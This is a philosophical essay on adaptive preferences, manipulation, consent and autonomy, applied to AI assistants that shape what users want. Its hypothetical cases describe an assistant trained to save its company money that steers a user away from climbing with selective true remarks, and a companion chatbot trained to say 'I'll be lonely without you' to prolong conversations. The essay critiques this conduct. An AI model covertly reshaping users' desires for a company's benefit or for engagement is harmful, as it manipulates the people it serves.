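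Nobody in these examples set out to change anyone's preference. That matters because we can accept someone's adapted preference and still object to whoever caused it. Similarly, Barnes (2009) insists in *Disability, Minority, and Difference* that her view of disability doesn't make it permissible to cause a disability or to withhold treatment for one. A disabled person can be entirely right to like her life, and a driver who disabled her by running her over has still wronged her.

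### Two climbers

Suppose Ruth and Clara each ask an AI assistant to help them climb more often. Ruth then has a fall that paralyses her legs. After a miserable winter, she asks the assistant what else she might do. It asks what she liked about climbing, and she says planning routes and being outdoors with friends. The assistant introduces her to hand-cycling and to a mountain rescue team that needs a radio operator. Two years later she loves both.

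Clara is healthy and goes on twelve trips a year. The company that runs her assistant charges her $240 a year and spends $30 per trip on bookings, calls and computing, so it loses $120 a year on her. The assistant, which the company trained to keep costs down, starts mentioning the rain, the long drive, recent accidents and a baking class nearby. Everything it tells her is true. By autumn she has sold her ropes, and she enjoys her weekends at home.

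Most people will approve of the first assistant and not the second, but the definitions of adaptive preference don't explain why. Baking and hand-cycling are both consistent with flourishing, so Nussbaum and Khader would object to neither woman's new preference. Clara might endorse hers on reflection, as Bruckner requires. Elster's signs give almost the wrong answer. Clara is free to climb or stay at home, so necessity hasn't shaped her preference, and her options never changed, so a change in them can't have reversed her ranking. Ruth preferred climbing to cycling when she could do both, and her ranking reversed when her options changed. Elster would excuse Ruth's change as character planning, but he has no obvious objection to Clara's unless it happened without her awareness.

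Colburn's test does better because the company's costs help explain Clara's new preference. The influence was covert if she would have ignored the remarks about rain had she known why the assistant was making them. But she might have been persuaded even if she had known, or the assistant could have disclosed its reasons and worn her down over a year, and in neither case would the test count the influence as covert.

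No one decided that the fox should stop wanting grapes, whereas Ruth decided for herself that she should stop wanting to climb. She could even have left the methods to the assistant, since Colburn grants that a person who fails to change her own wants might ask an expert in covert techniques to do it for her. She would still have made the decision, even though the techniques were hidden from her. Clara made no such decision. Kanwal and Tran distinguish the actions a system learns to take from the way its designers have it present information and options, and responsibility in Clara's case may be divided similarly. Somebody chose the training objective, though perhaps no one at the company wanted her to give up climbing.

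Clara could also still have gone climbing if her assistant had booked a hut, whereas Ruth's assistant couldn't restore the use of her legs. Zinke's rule permits changing people's preferences only when satisfying them is impossible, so it allows helping Ruth find new aims but not talking Clara out of climbing.

People adapt to what they *believe* is available, which is a further danger because an assistant may be the main source of those beliefs. If it told Clara every Thursday that the huts were full, she might talk herself out of wanting to climb, as the fox did with the grapes, without the assistant ever arguing against climbing. An assistant can also be wrong about what is possible without meaning harm. Some people with paralysed legs climb rock faces using their arms and a system of ropes. If an assistant steered Ruth to the radio without mentioning this, it would be making the kind of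 assumption Barnes warns about, and Ruth would adapt to a limit that didn't exist.

Finally, the company saves $360 a year when Clara stops climbing, whereas any relief the fox gets from giving up on the grapes is his own. Gain alone doesn't make influence wrong, since Ruth's physiotherapist is paid too, but it gives us reason to distrust the company's view of what is good for Clara or too difficult to arrange. We can check by asking whether the assistant would have made the same remarks if trips had cost the company nothing. Clara's would not have made them, though Ruth's would. If the trips were instead using up Clara's rent money, telling her so would be ordinary advice.

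The check isn't sufficient. An assistant with nothing to gain might overestimate the danger of climbing and talk Clara out of it. This assistant would pass, although Clara didn't choose the change and the mountains were open. I think whether the option was available and who decided matter more than whether the assistant gained. Gain mostly makes abuse more likely. Begon's distinction also applies to Clara's liking for quiet weekends, which may be a good guide to her interests now but is a bad guide to whether the assistant did what she asked.

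### When the assistant also measures the preference

Asking people what they want can change what they want, which weakens a defence the company might offer, that its assistant only follows Clara's choices. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people's expressed preferences depend on whether they have to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them, and on whether a doctor describes the same treatment by its survival rate or its death rate. After picking one option, people also often value it more and the rejected one less, especially if their initial preference was weak. An assistant that asks Clara each week to pick between a trip and a class records her preference and may also help form it.

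Economists commonly treat people's choices as evidence of what benefits them. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that an AI system may become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create, strengthen or narrow, and that people's choices are then weaker evidence.

A small model shows how this could happen to Clara without a single false measurement. Let a be the share of free weekends on which she would like to climb, and s the share of the assistant's suggestions that are climbing trips. Each month her appetite moves a quarter of the way towards what she is offered:

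new a = a + 0.25 × (s − a)

If the assistant offers trips exactly as often as she wants them, then s = a and nothing changes. If it offers them half as often, to save money, then s = a/2, and each month her appetite falls to 87.5 percent of what it was. If she starts out wanting trips on 80 percent of weekends, she wants them on about 16 percent after a year. This can happen even if the assistant measures her appetite correctly every month and reduces its offers only a little each time. The company can't justify offering so few trips by citing her lack of interest, because it caused that lack of interest by offering too few.

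## Persuasion, manipulation and other ways of changing what someone wants

Clara's assistant talked her out of climbing without telling her anything false. A friend just back from a frightening trip might have done the same by describing it, and few people would object. The difference may lie in how each influenced her, since both would have changed Clara rather than the world.

### Four kinds of influence

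*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work late. If she argues that shoppers stay out longer in summer and will bring them more commission, she is persuading them. Offering overtime pay is also persuasion, because it appeals openly to their judgement and they can turn the money down. Threatening to sack anyone who goes home is coercion, because it leaves them no acceptable alternative. Making that threat without the authority to sack anyone is manipulation, because the staff no longer understand the choice they face.

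Rational persuasion gives people reasons or incentives that they can examine and reject. Coercion usually doesn't change what they want. Staff who stay late under threat still want to go home, and can explain afterwards that they had no choice. If the threat lasted for years, they might stop wanting free evenings, but that would be adaptation to their circumstances.

Direct alteration acts on the brain or body without going through anything the person perceives or thinks about, as a drug or an implant would. It need not be hidden, as Parfit's example of the addictive injection shows.

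These categories cut across the distinction between changing the world and changing the person. The overtime pay and the threat both alter the staff's circumstances, but only the threat is objectionable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes Joel Rudinow's case of a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward and fakes a suicide attempt in front of a police officer. The hospital's psychiatrist isn't fooled, but the hospital's rules oblige her to admit him. He gets her to do so by changing her situation, not her beliefs or desires.

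### What makes influence manipulative

Suppose Irving has failed to persuade Tonya to do something. He might exaggerate its advantages, make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgement. Most people would call all of these manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what they have in common.

Susser and colleagues think manipulation is hidden influence. Suppose you love martinis but ought not to drink tonight. One group of friends parades martinis in front of you. Another group posts articles about alcohol and weight gain where you are likely to see them, and you stay sober without realising that they planned it. On this account, only the second group manipulated you, even though it led you to the better decision. You could see what the first group was doing and decide how to respond.

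Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, answers with cases of open manipulation, including one from Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and all weekend her father tells her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. She may know exactly what he is doing, but she feels terrible and cancels. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who recognizes a guilt trip has been coerced if she can't resist it, and persuaded by bad reasons if she can but doesn't. Neither description fits Janice well, because she could still have gone and her father relied more on repetition than on argument.

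Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, a salesman who plays on a customer's pride is not manipulating her once she sees through it. Whether he manipulated her would then depend on how alert she was. Susser and colleagues can partly answer this objection because they distinguish successful manipulation from manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to manipulate people. The salesman's appeal to her pride could still be a manipulative practice even if she sees through it.

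Other philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken strictly, this covers hypnosis and subliminal messages as popularly imagined, but none of Irving's tactics, since Tonya still thinks about what to do. If it instead covers any influence that isn't rational, it includes dressing up for a job interview. On Massimo Renzo's view, which avoids both problems, manipulators use a person's reasoning and interfere with it, so that she responds badly to the reasons she has. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there are several kinds of reason, and that accounts like this must specify which ones matter.

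Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that to manipulate people is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and desires should be for things we have reason to want. Noggle judges whether an influence is manipulative by whether the influencer thinks the result would fall short of these ideals. Iago manipulates Othello because he tries to make him jealous while knowing that Othello has no grounds for jealousy. This account has trouble with the case of Janice's father, who seems to manipulate her by trying to make her feel guilty, but sincerely thinks that she ought to feel that way. Barnhill avoids the problem by using an objective standard instead of the influencer's opinion.

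Nagging is also a problem for Noggle's account. A teenager who nags his mother for a phone until she gives in has not obviously given her a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. In later work, Noggle replies that such pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. This reply fits the case if the mother still thinks the phone is a bad idea when she buys it, but less well if she has sensibly decided that it is worth buying to have a quiet house.

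Klenk argues instead that manipulation is careless influence. One person manipulates another if he tries to get her to do, think or feel something and doesn't care whether his method reveals to her any reasons she has for it. Klenk now calls this the indifference view because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, "carelessness" misleadingly suggested laziness, but many manipulators plan with great care. On this view, the father's guilt trip is manipulation if he chose it for its effect and would have used it whether or not it showed Janice a reason to stay at home.

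An obvious objection to Klenk's account of manipulation is that it's too broad, since it would include most selling and distracting a toddler from an electric socket. Klenk accepts this but replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. His reply is consistent, but it means we can no longer tell whether an influence is objectionable just by knowing that it's manipulative.

### Whether a trained system can manipulate

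Suppose a companion chatbot tries different ways of saying goodbye. On average, people stay for one more minute after "Good night" and five more after "I'll be lonely without you". Training rewards longer conversations, so the chatbot comes to use the second farewell. Many users then grow attached to the chatbot, though nobody wrote the line or planned the attachment.

Two of the accounts above may not count this case as manipulation. Susser and colleagues require that somebody intended to hide the influence. They argue that people expect to miss some causes of their choices, but don't expect others to meddle deliberately. Noggle's account requires an influencer with a view about which mental states are faulty. A chatbot without such an intention or view has not manipulated anyone on either account. A manager who noticed the effect and concealed it might have the intention that Susser and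 colleagues require, but a manager who never looked would not.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several responses. We could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, say that machines manipulate in a looser sense, or blame designers who took too little care to prevent it. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* recommends classifying influence by whether it is accidental, so that the classification covers recommender systems and generative AI. The chatbot's farewell was not accidental in this sense, because training selected it for its effect on users.

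Klenk's definition still requires an aim, but its other condition is unusually easy to check in a trained system. Training would have favoured the farewell even if it had revealed no reason to stay, because the reward counted only minutes. Klenk similarly suggests asking whether the designers of Headspace, a meditation app, chose its reminders to show people reasons to meditate, or to increase use of the app whether or not the reminders showed such reasons.

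Klenk also suspected that machines could hardly avoid manipulating people, because most machines couldn't understand causes, let alone reasons. Language models have made that argument outdated, since they can explain at length why someone should or shouldn't take a job. But a system that can give good reasons may still have learned to give whichever reasons persuade people.

A simpler rule would let an AI inform people as long as it isn't trying to influence what they end up wanting. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay on AI alignment, objects that this rule would make AI useless for explaining anything new and difficult. A good explainer notices where people are confused and tries to correct the confusion, and their new understanding will affect what they want. Clara's friend, for example, may have cared very much whether she understood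 the danger.

### Whether reasons can change a desire

All these accounts contrast manipulation with some better way of influencing people, usually giving them reasons. The contrast is clearest for beliefs. A timetable can show a man that he is wrong about when the last train leaves, but it is much less obvious what could show him that he was wrong to want to live by the sea.

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that a desire can be unreasonable only if it depends on a false belief, and even then the fault lies in the belief. Bernard Williams gave the example of a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix one from a bottle that contains petrol. If someone tells him, he will stop wanting to drink what is in the bottle, because he wanted it only as a way of getting gin. That desire is instrumental, meaning that he has it for the sake of something else. When someone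 wants a thing for its own sake, the desire is basic, and on Hume's view no evidence can show that it is mistaken. Hume said it was "not contrary to reason" to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger.

This still leaves plenty of room to argue about how someone pursues a goal. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. They cite research showing that people often keep a goal while changing how they pursue it. If Clara climbs to stay fit, a Humean can try to persuade her that swimming would work as well, but that argument gives her no reason to stop if she climbs for the sake of climbing.

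Others think there can be reasons for or against basic desires too. Anscombe imagined someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. If he can't say what is desirable about having it, we don't know what to make of his claim to want it. Parfit described a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't mind pain he will suffer on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs, but his preference seems irrational because the day of the week is no reason to mind agony less. If desires are beliefs about reasons, as Gregory holds, argument could also correct them.

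Sharon Street defends the Humean side by arguing that someone like Parfit's man, if we imagine him in full and consistent detail, looks alien rather than mistaken. I find Parfit's verdict more convincing, but a theory that rules out indifference to Tuesdays doesn't tell us whether to prefer climbing or baking. Both are worth wanting, and an assistant is much more likely to move someone between two such desires than to make her want a saucer of mud.

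The dispute also affects the accounts of manipulation. On Noggle's account, we should ideally desire only what we have reason to want. If Hume is right, no basic desire can fall short of that ideal, so instilling one would be manipulation only if the influencer mistakenly thought the desire fell short, or also tried to induce false beliefs or unsuitable emotions. Klenk's account may instead count too much as manipulation. If there are no reasons for a basic desire, nobody can choose a method of influence because it reveals those reasons, so giving a student a love of Bach starts to look manipulative.

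Klenk's example of Zaire is a hard case for defining manipulation. Zaire works in online marketing and has no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision. Klenk considers this manipulation. Susser and colleagues would have to disagree if nothing about the influence is hidden from her. The advertisements may not have given her any false beliefs. A Humean would add that there is no truth about whether she should want children, so the advertisements could not have revealed or concealed one.

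### Exposure, habit and example

People acquire many tastes without any argument, as when someone comes to like olives by eating them. Kanwal and Tran cite John Dewey's view that people discover goals while acting, Gabriel Tarde's that desires spread by imitation, and Aristotle's that moral education should shape desire through habit. Franklin and colleagues add that people tend to prefer activities they find easier, so learning a skill can lead to a new taste. A girl who watches her brother play chess may take it up, get good at it and come to love it, though nobody gave her a reason to. A rule that allowed only rational persuasion would forbid her brother's influence on her.

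Exposure isn't always so innocent. Kanwal and Tran say that YouTube's recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend. A designer can't show that such a system is harmless just by pointing out that something has to come first in any list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers the same defence of nudges with the example of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a packed subway car. He is bound to bump into people, and he uses this as cover to bump a rival candidate out of the door as it closes. Clara's assistant likewise had to mention either the climbing trip or the baking class first, but this doesn't excuse choosing the order to save the company money.

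### Legitimate change and permissible change

Since exposure may or may not be harmless, we need a way to judge how a desire changes. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann judges legitimacy by how the change comes about, not by whether the new value is good.

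Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening to jazz until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. Finley keeps watching videos from a recommender system and becomes obsessed with jazz. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate, Elsa's illegitimate, and Finley's partly both, based on how far each person directed the process and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

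Daniel couldn't fully appreciate what was good about jazz until he liked it, so he couldn't have started from a complete argument for liking it. Ammann borrows Agnes Callard's idea of a proleptic reason, which rests on a partial grasp of a value that the person hopes to understand better later. If such reasons exist, people can reasonably acquire a basic desire without proof that they should have it. A Humean could reply that Daniel simply had an earlier desire to share his friend's pleasure in the music.

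Requiring that people always be able to stop would be too strict. Alice deliberately gave up some of her ability to change course when she made her request about fast food. Ammann accepts that a test of legitimacy will sometimes forbid good changes, such as making everyone peaceful at the press of a button.

Ammann also connects legitimacy with direction of fit. Once we accept that values can change, it becomes unclear when the world should change to fit our values and when our values may change to fit the world. Someone who never let the world change their values could never improve them.

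Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change, permissible preference change and outright preference manipulation, but don't define them. They say people have strong reason to want anything that changes their preferences to be non-manipulative, to be intended to serve their best interests, and to help them towards their goals. The last condition is partly based on libertarian paternalism, which favours guiding people towards the ends they already have over changing those ends. Applied strictly, this condition would count against a teacher who gives a student an interest she never asked for. The three conditions also allow for changes that are neither permissible nor manipulative, since an open and honest influence can still serve only the person exerting it.

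### Five cases

Suppose a student takes piano lessons only to pass an exam. Her teacher plays her Bach, points out how the melodies answer one another and has her practise every day, and she comes to love the music. A gambler asks a therapist to help him lose the urge to bet, and the therapist has him sit through the urge until it fades. An advertiser puts up posters of friends laughing on a beach with a fizzy drink, though he doesn't believe the drink has anything to do with friendship. A companion chatbot tells its user that it will be lonely. An official sincerely believes that a town's residents have every reason to stay, and he secretly adds a drug to their water so that they stop wanting to move away.

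In the table, "yes" counts against the influence.

| Question | Music teacher | Therapist | Advertiser | Companion chatbot | Drug in the water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone intentionally hide the influence? | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Did it work without reasoning? | Partly | Largely | Largely | Partly | Yes |
| Did the influencer think the new state faulty? | No | No | Yes | Not unless it has such views | No |
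| Did the influencer disregard whether the method revealed reasons? | No | Perhaps | Yes | Yes, if training gives it an aim | Yes |
| Was the person unable to direct or stop the change? | No | No | Partly | More so as attachment grows | Yes |
| Did it fail to serve the person's interests or goals? | No | No | Usually | Often | Yes |

Only the drug fails the test of hidden influence, but the advertiser would fail it too if he secretly targeted people at their loneliest moments. Susser and colleagues discuss a leaked Facebook document, reported in 2017, that described how the company could tell when teenagers felt stressed or defeated. They call targeting advertisements at such moments manipulative "beyond any doubt", though Facebook denied offering this kind of targeting.

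Noggle's test gives the strangest result, because it doesn't count the sincere official's drugging of the town as manipulation. Drugging a town may be a worse wrong that needs its own name, but if so, forbidding manipulation isn't enough to protect people's desires.

The therapist is hard to place on Klenk's account. He and the gambler may have talked through the reasons for giving up betting, but he chose the exercise because it weakens the urge, not because it reveals anything. The last two questions give the most plausible results overall, though the last one gives a plausible result for the music teacher only if we count her student's new love of Bach as serving the student's interests, since the student had no such goal when she enrolled.

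The essay on empowerment raises a doubt about all such verdicts. People tend to call an influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't, so the answers in the table might only reflect our approval of music and disapproval of drugged water. We can check this by changing the result and keeping the method the same. Suppose the drug made the residents kinder to their neighbours. Many people would object less, but the official would still have hidden it, and the residents still couldn't have stopped it. The results of those two tests therefore don't just reflect whether we like the outcome.

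Almost the same method can also deserve a different verdict. Suppose a woman can't leave the town because she is caring for her mother, and her longing to move away makes her miserable. She asks her doctor for the official's drug and takes it every morning, knowing what it does. The drug acts on her brain as it does on her neighbours', and involves as little reasoning, but she chose to take it and can stop.

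## Consent beforehand and approval afterwards

The woman who takes the official's drug so she can bear to stay with her mother agreed to the change, but her neighbours did not. This suggests a rule that an AI may change what a person wants if she approves of the change. The rule leaves the decision to her, so nobody needs a theory of what is good for her. But she might approve before the change or only after it, and she might like her new desire while objecting to how she got it.

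### Consent beforehand

Consent changes what other people may do to us. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, quotes Heidi Hurd's remark that it turns "a theft into a gift, and a trespass into a dinner party". Enoch thinks consent has this power because it is good for people to control their own lives, which can mean having sovereignty or what he calls nonalienation. A person has sovereignty over a matter if she has the final say on it, and nonalienation if her own deep commitments determine the outcome. A doctor who secretly cured a smoker of her craving might serve her lifelong commitment to her health, but he would have denied her the final say.

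The advantage of asking beforehand is that the change hasn't yet affected the person who answers. Her answer can still be worthless for other reasons. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Pettigrew imagines a patient who signs a consent form because her family has threatened to cut her off if she doesn't. A surgeon who knows about the threat does wrong by operating.

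Earlier influence can also produce the consent. Suppose an assistant spends six months telling Martin how unhappy ambitious people are, and then asks whether he would like help becoming less ambitious. He says yes. The assistant asked before the final step, but by then it had already made most of the change. "Beforehand" therefore has to mean before the influence began, and that moment may be hard to find if Martin has talked to the assistant every day for years.

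Requiring prior consent also binds people to an earlier outlook. The piano student who wanted only to pass her exam would have seen no point in coming to love Bach. If her teacher had asked first and taken her answer as final, he could only have prepared her for the exam. The same would be true of any education whose worth people can see only after they have had it.

In Pettigrew's example, Holt has never wanted children but agrees to have one to escape social penalties and pressure from a partner. Looking after the child changes how Holt sees the work. Imaginative play that once seemed dull now seems part of forming a bond. Pettigrew thinks that if Holt later agrees to a second child, this consent is fully effective, because Holt's new values came from paying attention to what parenthood is like. This doesn't mean the partner was entitled to apply the pressure. But when Holt was first reluctant,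 Holt didn't know what raising this child would be like, and nobody could have fully explained it.

One way round this is to ask for consent to the process instead of the result. The piano student agreed to lessons knowing that they sometimes change what people enjoy. This approach allows for discovery, but it also permits much else. A user who tells an assistant to "help me grow" has agreed to a process so vague that it could cover almost anything the assistant did next.

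### Why approval afterwards is weak evidence

Asking afterwards avoids this difficulty, since the student who loves Bach can say from experience whether the lessons were worth it. But an influence strong enough to change a desire may also change how the person judges the new desire, a problem Paul and Sunstein raised about nudges. When it does, she will approve whether or not the change was good, so her approval is weak evidence that it was.

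Suppose that half the changes an assistant might make to a person's desires are good for her. If the assistant leaves her judgement alone, she approves of 90 percent of the good changes and 20 percent of the bad ones. Her approval then raises the chance that a change was good from 50 percent to about 82 percent, or 90 in 110. If the assistant also affects her judgement, suppose she approves of 95 percent of the good changes and 90 percent of the bad ones. Her approval then raises the chance to only about 51 percent, or 95 in 185.

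Her disapproval would still be informative. She would object to 5 percent of the good changes and 10 percent of the bad ones, so two thirds of the changes she objected to would be bad. A company that has been influencing its users can therefore expect to learn more from their complaints than from their praise.

### Frankfurt on wanting to want

Harry Frankfurt made the idea of approving of one's desires more precise. People have desires about their desires, which he calls second-order desires. If someone wants a particular desire to move her to act, she has a second-order volition. Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* explains the difference with the example of a psychologist who treats drug addicts. She might want to feel their craving to understand it, without wanting to take any drugs. An assistant that ordered drugs for her because she wanted to feel the craving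 would have badly misunderstood her.

An unwilling addict takes the drug although he wants a different desire to move him. Frankfurt contrasts people like him with the wanton, who has no second-order volitions and doesn't care which of his desires moves him. Frankfurt later added that a person must be satisfied with her second-order desire. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) explains this satisfaction as having no even higher-order aversion to that desire.

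On this account, an AI may give someone a desire if she wants that desire to move her. This gives the right answer for a smoker who wants to be rid of her craving. But a helper can end an unwilling addict's conflict by removing either his craving or his objection to it. The choice between changing the world and changing the person therefore arises again for his desires about his own desires, with the craving in the place of the world.

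According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), the strict version of such a view counts an addict as governing himself if he has no objection to his addiction, wherever his attitudes came from. Frankfurt seems to have wanted more than agreement between the levels of desire. In a passage quoted in Pomona College's notes, he says that a person can feel a lack of freedom when he realises that the agreement is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". If an assistant made an addict content with his addiction, the agreement would not be his own doing, but he would feel the lack of freedom only if he found out and minded.

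A third level of desire could check the second, but someone could have tampered with that level too. Hyun (1999) concludes in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* that adding levels can never guarantee that a choice is the person's own. Gerald Dworkin proposed that a person must also come to identify with her desires independently. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, quotes him as ruling out influences that make this process "in some way alien to the individual". This describes the problem correctly, but we would still need to know which influences make the process alien. Vice thinks identification and independence are not enough.

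### Christman on learning where a desire came from

John Christman's answer is to look at how the desire developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's original conditions, on which a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. she did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
2. this lack of resistance was not due to factors that inhibit self-reflection;
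3. her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Martin's assistant could apply the first condition by showing him six months of its remarks about unhappy executives and explaining why it made them. If he is indignant, his new modesty fails the condition. If he says that he needed to hear the remarks, the other two conditions still need to be checked.

In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), Christman criticises Robert Young's view that a desire is autonomous if the person still identifies with it after learning its source. Severe conditioning could make her identify with it even then. Asking whether the desire fits with the rest of her life doesn't help either, since somebody could manipulate her entire life in a coherent way. Christman excludes these cases by requiring that nothing has inhibited her reflection, but anyone applying the test then needs another way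 to find out whether something has.

Christman revised the account in 2009, partly because few people wholeheartedly endorse everything about themselves. A man may regard his stubbornness as his own without being pleased about it. The new test is whether the person would be alienated from the trait after sustained reflection on its history, meaning she would feel and judge that it has no acceptable place in the story of her life. In *Autonomous by default*, Quante (2012) objects that it is unclear how much alienation this means. The test is as demanding as the one it replaced if any dissatisfaction counts, and too weak if only deep alienation does.

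Under the weak reading, an assistant could slowly make many small changes to a person, and each would pass if the person found it slightly regrettable but could live with it.

### Mele's two fathers

Alfred Mele uses two cases to show that how people feel about their values now is not enough to make their actions free. De Marco (2021) retells them in *Nonconsensual neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action*. Pat was a mediocre father who felt guilty and worked for years to become a devoted one. Paul was also a mediocre father, but he had long identified with his selfish values. While Paul slept, scientists erased those values and implanted many of Pat's. Paul woke up wanting to borrow money for his daughter's college fees. This surprised him, but after thinking it over he wholeheartedly embraced his new outlook. Both men took out the loan and would give the same reasons for it, but only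 Pat seems to have acted freely.

Mele's explanation is a historical condition. A person does not act freely if three things are all true. First, for years he had values that ruled out even wanting to act this way, and he was responsible for having them. Second, a recent intervention bypassed his capacity to control his own mind and suddenly transformed those values, and he neither consented to this nor was responsible for it. Third, his new values leave him unable to do otherwise, or able to do so only because of other values that the same intervention gave him.

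This is a condition on free action, so it doesn't directly show what anyone may do to Paul. It also covers only sudden changes, so it would not apply if an assistant made Paul a devoted father over five years. But Mele offers it as only one way of losing freedom, so we can't conclude that Paul would be free after the gradual change.

De Marco considers whether Paul could later make his new values his own. Giving him time to reflect isn't enough, because Paul did reflect that morning, and the implanted values wholly guided his reflection. De Marco contrasts Paul with Judith, whose manipulators implanted only a single strong desire to punch her friend Jane. The rest of Judith's outlook is intact, so her approval carries some weight if she thinks about the desire and keeps it.

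It may be more useful to ask what a person's approval depends on than whether she approves. A former smoker may be glad she quit because she wants to see her grandchildren grow up, which she also wanted when she smoked. Alice's approval, however, depends on a lack of concern that her assistant caused.

Mele thinks Paul might eventually embrace fatherhood on the basis of a value he already held. Suppose he has always valued his own happiness above everything, the scientists left this value alone, and over a year he learns that his children make him happiest. But his children may make him happy only because of what the scientists implanted. An older value is a good basis for approval only if the influence hasn't changed what satisfies it.

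### Enoch on approval that injustice has shaped

Enoch doubts that any test based only on a person's own attitudes can work. In his example, which resembles Khader's case of the woman who eats last and least, a woman goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. Wives in her society often do this, and she identifies with the preference completely. She has no higher-order desire that conflicts with it, so she passes Frankfurt's test. She also passes Christman's if her critical reflection supports the preference. Enoch thinks her wholehearted approval may show only how deeply she is oppressed.

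The fault can't lie in what she wants. In a society without such norms, a woman might go hungry for her husband out of love, and Enoch would accept that choice as her own. If someone used unjust means to give a person better preferences, those preferences would still not be fully that person's own. Enoch concludes that a preference is less than autonomous when injustice towards the person shaped it in the appropriate way, "even if endorsed". The qualification about the appropriate way excludes cases such as a kidnapped man who learns to love the piano because there happened to be one in the room. The kidnapping was unjust, but his love of the piano had nothing to do with its injustice.

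Preferences with this kind of history also weaken consent. Suppose a woman gives away her musical instruments because she has come to prefer philosophy to composing. If her preference changed because she lacked the talent to compose, whoever receives the instruments may keep them. But if it changed because someone lied to her about her talent, her consent may not have its full force, even if the recipient isn't the person who lied.

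Enoch's test works well when an assistant lies or hides options, because we can recognise those as wrongs before asking how they affected anyone's desires. It helps less when an assistant says only true things but patiently steers the user. We would first have to know whether the steering wronged her, and Enoch accepts that defining this wrong as damage to her autonomy would be circular, because the wrong is supposed to explain the damage.

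Enoch also lets people make such a preference their own by endorsing it later. Perhaps they have to understand what went wrong and accept the preference anyway. Their motives for accepting it must also be free of the defect, so the woman who goes hungry can't make her preference her own by appealing to a wife's duty.

### Requiring both approvals

If each kind of approval has a weakness, an obvious remedy is to require both. The person must then consent before the change can produce their approval, and still approve once they know what they consented to.

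Smoking is the easiest case. A smoker asks for treatment, loses her craving and is glad. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) notes, addicted smokers can be autonomous in general but unable to control their smoking, so her addiction is no reason to doubt her consent. But the rule forbids secretly treating a smoker who has refused, even if he would be grateful for the rest of his life.

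Religious conversion is a harder case for the rule that a person must consent beforehand. An unbeliever joins a church choir for the music, and two years later she believes in God and is thankful that she joined. She would have refused if the choirmaster had offered to convert her. The rule therefore forbids her conversion if she had to consent to the result, but allows it if she only had to agree to join, knowing that the congregation hoped to win her over. Her later gratitude doesn't settle the matter, because a believer who lost her faith among sceptical friends might be just as thankful.

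Whether Ulysses approves of being restrained depends on when he is asked. He orders the crew to tie him to the mast, begs them to free him while the Sirens sing, and is glad of the ropes once the ship is past. The crew therefore has both his prior consent and his later approval, if "afterwards" means after the song. But if the song changed its hearers permanently, Ulysses would resent the ropes for the rest of his life. The crew would never get his later approval, although they did exactly what he asked and saved him from drowning. Requiring that approval would then rule out the rescue only because the song had corrupted his judgement.

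A child can't consent to her upbringing, so the rule would forbid it. Enoch argues in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* that what someone would have agreed to can sometimes make a moral difference, but a newborn has no outlook from which to agree. If we consult the adult she will become, her parents will have helped to form the person who approves of them. Upbringing needs a different standard, and the encyclopedia's account of personal autonomy suggests one. It describes a person whose education took away her ability to question her own attitudes, and who is in effect governed by those who programmed her. Parents at least avoid doing this to their daughter if they leave her able to reject what they taught her.

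### Preferences about how one's preferences change

An assistant that can ask a person about her meta-preferences may learn which changes she would accept. Franklin and colleagues mention people who want to get rid of their racist instincts. They distinguish such wishes from "preference-change preferences", which concern how one's preferences form. Someone might be willing to become more patient through practice but not through a drug.

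Many theories say that what matters is what a person would want if she were calm and informed and had time to think. Franklin and colleagues point out that those requirements are themselves meta-preferences. Some people feel that they learn what they truly want at the most emotional moments of their lives. A designer who builds an assistant to serve what such a person would want when calm overrides her view of when she knows what she wants, without asking her.

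These preferences can conflict. A jealous husband may want to be less jealous but not want a machine working on his feelings. His assistant can satisfy both preferences if it can refer him to a therapist. If it can't, his wish to be less jealous doesn't amount to consent for the assistant to work on his feelings itself. Meta-preferences can also conflict with ordinary ones. A woman may love her grandmother's dumplings but think, without much conviction, that she ought to prefer salads. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong first-order one, so her assistant shouldn't treat a passing remark about salads as an instruction to change her tastes.

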